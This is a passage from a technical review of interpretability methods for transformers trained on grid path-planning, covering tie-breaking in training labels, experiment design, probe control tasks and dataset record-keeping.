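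To find out when a model no longer depends on the record of past moves, the researchers set the activations of earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer at a time. The Foraging model could not complete loops of 4 to 12 steps when this was done in the early layers, but it completed all of them when it was done at layer 8 or later. A linear probe for the cells' coordinates also peaked at layer 8, where it explained 93% of the variation, so the model had apparently built a map by then. In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually as the zeroing moved to later layers, which suggests that these models kept relying on the direction words.

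The models Baumgartner and colleagues compared differed in more than their training data, which complicates their conclusion that exploratory data encourages maps while goal-directed data encourages methods that depend on the path. The Foraging model trained for 2 epochs in batches of 16, and the SP-Hamiltonian model for 12 epochs in batches of 256. The Foraging model also had to predict every step of its walk, including the names of cells it returned to, which directly rewards keeping track of position. The loss for the shortest-path models covered only the final path. After removing the direction words, the researchers tested the two kinds of model on different tasks.

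Labels are another possible cause. On an open 4 × 4 grid, 144 of the 240 ordered pairs of cells (60%) lie in different rows and columns, so they have several shortest paths, and opposite corners have 20. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the researchers chose the target path. If they used a solver that breaks ties in a fixed order, the shortest-path labels were much more predictable than the random walks. Retraining the shortest-path model with random tie-breaking would show whether less predictable labels are enough to produce a map.

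The SP-Hamiltonian model also represented cells on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal centre line almost identically. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the walks in its training data. That explanation is incomplete, because rotating a square grid by 90 degrees turns each such walk into another one, so the full set of walks favours neither centre line. A rule such as "horizontal before vertical" treats the two directions differently, but so might the program that generated the walks or the model's random starting weights.

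A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the same walks and retraining with horizontal-first and vertical-first targets, each from several sets of random starting weights. If the mirror line turns when the rule changes, the labels caused it. If it stays the same in every run, the walks are a more likely cause. If it varies between runs with the same rule, the starting weights are a more likely cause. The mirroring itself also needs checking, because the paper's examples pair cells two apart, such as (0, 0) and (0, 2), but mirror images on a board four cells wide are always one or three apart.

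### Training with opposed rules

None of these studies compares mechanisms under different tie-breaking rules with everything else fixed. The following design would do so. It uses five training sets and the same architecture for all of them:

1. Every problem, labelled by a fixed rule.
2. The same problems, labelled by the reverse of that rule.
3. The same problems, with a fresh random choice among the optimal plans at each pass.
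4. Only the problems with one optimal plan.
5. A sample of all the problems with the same size and the same mix of distances as the fourth set, labelled by the fixed rule.

The second set of labels should reverse the tie-breaking rule's whole order of preference. If the rule prefers right, then down, then left, then up, the reverse order (up, left, down, right) gives the opposite answer in every two-way tie. Swapping rows and columns instead gives down, right, up, left, which still chooses "down" in a tie between down and left.

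A theoretical result gives reason to expect opposed rules to affect a model's weights. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified one-layer transformer trained on paths through one fixed graph. This model scores each possible next node by adding two learned numbers, one for the pair of current node and next node, and one for the pair of target and next node. They proved that if the training data contains paths to a target but none that enters a particular node, training keeps lowering that node's number for that target.

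On a 2 × 2 grid, "right before down" labels never include the bottom-left cell on the way to the bottom-right one. Training therefore lowers the weight for the route through that cell, even though both routes are equally short. Under "down before right", training instead lowers the weight for the route through the top-right cell. The proof does not cover deeper models that receive a new graph in every prompt, so the experiment would be informative.

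The first three sets contain the same number of problems and the same number of examples. Two studies of multiple solutions held only one of these numbers fixed, which makes their results harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues fixed the number of examples, so more paths per question meant fewer questions, and accuracy fell. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, fixed the maps, so more solutions per map meant more training examples. When they gave a model all the shortest solutions to each of 1,000 maps, instead of one solution each, its accuracy on 10 × 10 maps with more distant goals rose from 55% to 85%. Both comparisons measured only the models' answers.

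The fifth set checks whether filtering affects the mechanism for reasons other than ties. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies whether transformers can tell if two nodes are connected, a question with only one correct answer. Whether a model learns a general algorithm still depends on the training graphs, including how far apart their nodes can be. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* includes a similar control. Adding arbitrary redundancy to the reasoning did not help, so length alone does not explain why the models trained on inefficient reasoning generalized better.

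### Test problems and predictions

The test set should contain tied and unique problems of the same length. Blocking one cell often turns a tied problem into a unique one. If the goal is one column right and one row down, blocking the cell below the start leaves only RD, and blocking the cell to the right leaves only DR. If the test set uses both versions equally often, neither tie-breaking rule has an advantage.

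On the unique problems, every scoring method accepts the same answer, so a difference in accuracy must come from what the models learned. On the tied problems, the researcher needs two scores, one that accepts any optimal move and one that counts how often the model follows the fixed rule. If all the models are optimal and have learned their labels, the second score should be near 100% for the first training set, 0% for the second and 50% for the third, if a fair coin breaks each tie. These scores show only that the models answer differently. To compare mechanisms, the researcher must run the same probes and patching experiments on all the models, with metrics that do not depend on the training labels.

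| What determines the mechanism | Fixed and reversed rules | Random labels | Unique problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Same mechanism | Same mechanism | Same mechanism |
| The particular rule | Opposed mechanisms, such as columns first and rows first | No consistent preference for either | No consistent preference for either |
| Predictable labels | Same mechanism | A different mechanism | Same as with fixed rules |
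| The absence of ties | Same mechanism | Same mechanism | Different, even from the fifth set |

Several causes may contribute to the finding. Two networks can also differ by chance, so the researcher should train several networks on each set of labels, each from different starting weights, and reuse those weights across sets. If the labeling rule has no effect, all five of five pairs of networks will still differ in the same direction 6.3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). With six pairs, this falls to 3.1%.

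### Checks on a finished model

Retraining is often impossible for a large general-purpose model, but a researcher can still test whether the labels influenced the analysis. They can report results separately for each number of optimal plans, comparing only problems of the same length. They can also renumber the nodes and see whether the path the model chooses follows the lower numbers or stays on the same route through the graph.

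On a grid, the equivalent check is to swap rows and columns and compare the routes. A left-right reflection cannot reveal a preference for horizontal moves, because it leaves horizontal moves horizontal.

A researcher can also test whether a probe learned the tie-breaking rule from its labels. This requires training one probe on all states and another only on states with a single optimal move, where the rule has no influence, and then applying both to tied states. If the first probe picks the rule's move in every tie and the second picks it half the time, the first has learned the rule. If the second also picks that move in 90% of ties, the preference may come from the activations, and the researcher can check whether the model tends to make the same move. The second probe's training set needs equal numbers of each direction, because otherwise the probe may favour the most common one.

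### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

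On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

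Copying this method directly could give false reassurance in planning. A researcher might assign a random direction to each position of the goal relative to the agent. On an open grid, a linear probe could fail to learn these random labels but easily learn the rule "right before down", which needs only one bit. The probe's selectivity would then be high even if the activations contained no plan.

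*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a second control that suits this problem better. Its probes separate successful from failed states, and the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the text. A grid study could shuffle labels among states whose goals have the same relative position. On an open grid with a fixed rule, these states all share one label, so shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is zero, which correctly shows that the goal's relative position was enough to predict the label. With walls, the labels of these states can differ, and a probe that beats the control must be using more than relative position.

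For probes of future moves, a researcher can swap whole plans between problems as a control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this kind of control to other sequence tasks, with ten shuffles for each of three model seeds. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes scored about 50%, and the real probes at least 99.97%. In planning, the control's score would often be much higher. From the corner of an open 10 × 10 board, "right before down" plans end with "down" for 91% of goals, so a probe can usually predict the last move without any information about the specific problem.

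*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. It also criticises control tasks for giving each word one label, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Tied states are similarly ambiguous, so a control for set-valued labels should assign random sets of moves with the same sizes as the real sets.

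The paper proposes measuring a gain instead:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

T is the label, R is the activation and c(R) is a simpler summary of the activation. H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known. If c(R) keeps only the goal's relative position, the gain is how much the rest of the activation helps to predict the optimal moves. On an open grid, the gain is zero. The paper also proves that activations cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. In planning, the prompt already determines every optimal move, so probes can show only how accessible that information is.

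Selectivity is also a poor basis for comparing models, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. A study should therefore report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, not just the difference between them.

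### Choosing labels for a research question

| Question | Labels for the analysis | Test problems | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know what is optimal? | All optimal moves | Tied and unique, with walls | Train the same probe on the goal's relative position alone |
| Which plan has it chosen? | The model's own plan | Tied | Run each problem many times |
| Does it compare alternatives? | The distance along each route | Loops with routes of similar or equal length | Lengthen one route and see whether the choice changes |
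| How deep does it look ahead? | The only correct first move | Branches of equal length | Change the depth but not the number of branches |
| How does it break ties? | The model's own moves | Tied | Rename nodes, or swap rows and columns |

The question about depth requires unique answers because ties can make a problem look harder than it is. Saparov and colleagues define "lookahead" as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a model can stop searching once it has found the goal or ruled out every other branch. If two separate chains of ten edges both lead from start to goal, both first moves are correct and the model does not need to look ahead. But treating one of the chains as a wrong branch gives a lookahead of about ten.

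### What a dataset should record

Later researchers can apply most of these treatments to an existing dataset if its builder saves enough information. For an open grid with the goal two columns right and one row down, a record could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of an optimal plan | 3 |
| Optimal moves at the start | Right, down |
| Number of optimal plans | 3 |
| Recorded plan | RRD |
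| Tie-breaking rule | Right before down |
| Solver | Name, version, order of neighbours and random seed |
| Label creation | Before or after renaming; stored once or drawn afresh |

The record should list the optimal moves for every state the model might reach, since the model may leave the recorded route. The solver's version matters because an update can change the order in which the solver visits neighbours, which can change the labels.

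Measures of difficulty should not depend on the recorded plan either. RRD has one turn and RDR has two, so the same problem could seem easier or harder depending on which one is the label. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid this by using the smallest number of turns among all shortest paths.

If the builder of a dataset filtered out tied problems, they should report what share the filter removed at each distance. From the corner of an open 10 × 10 board, for example, the filter removes half of the three-move problems and 80% of the nine-move problems.
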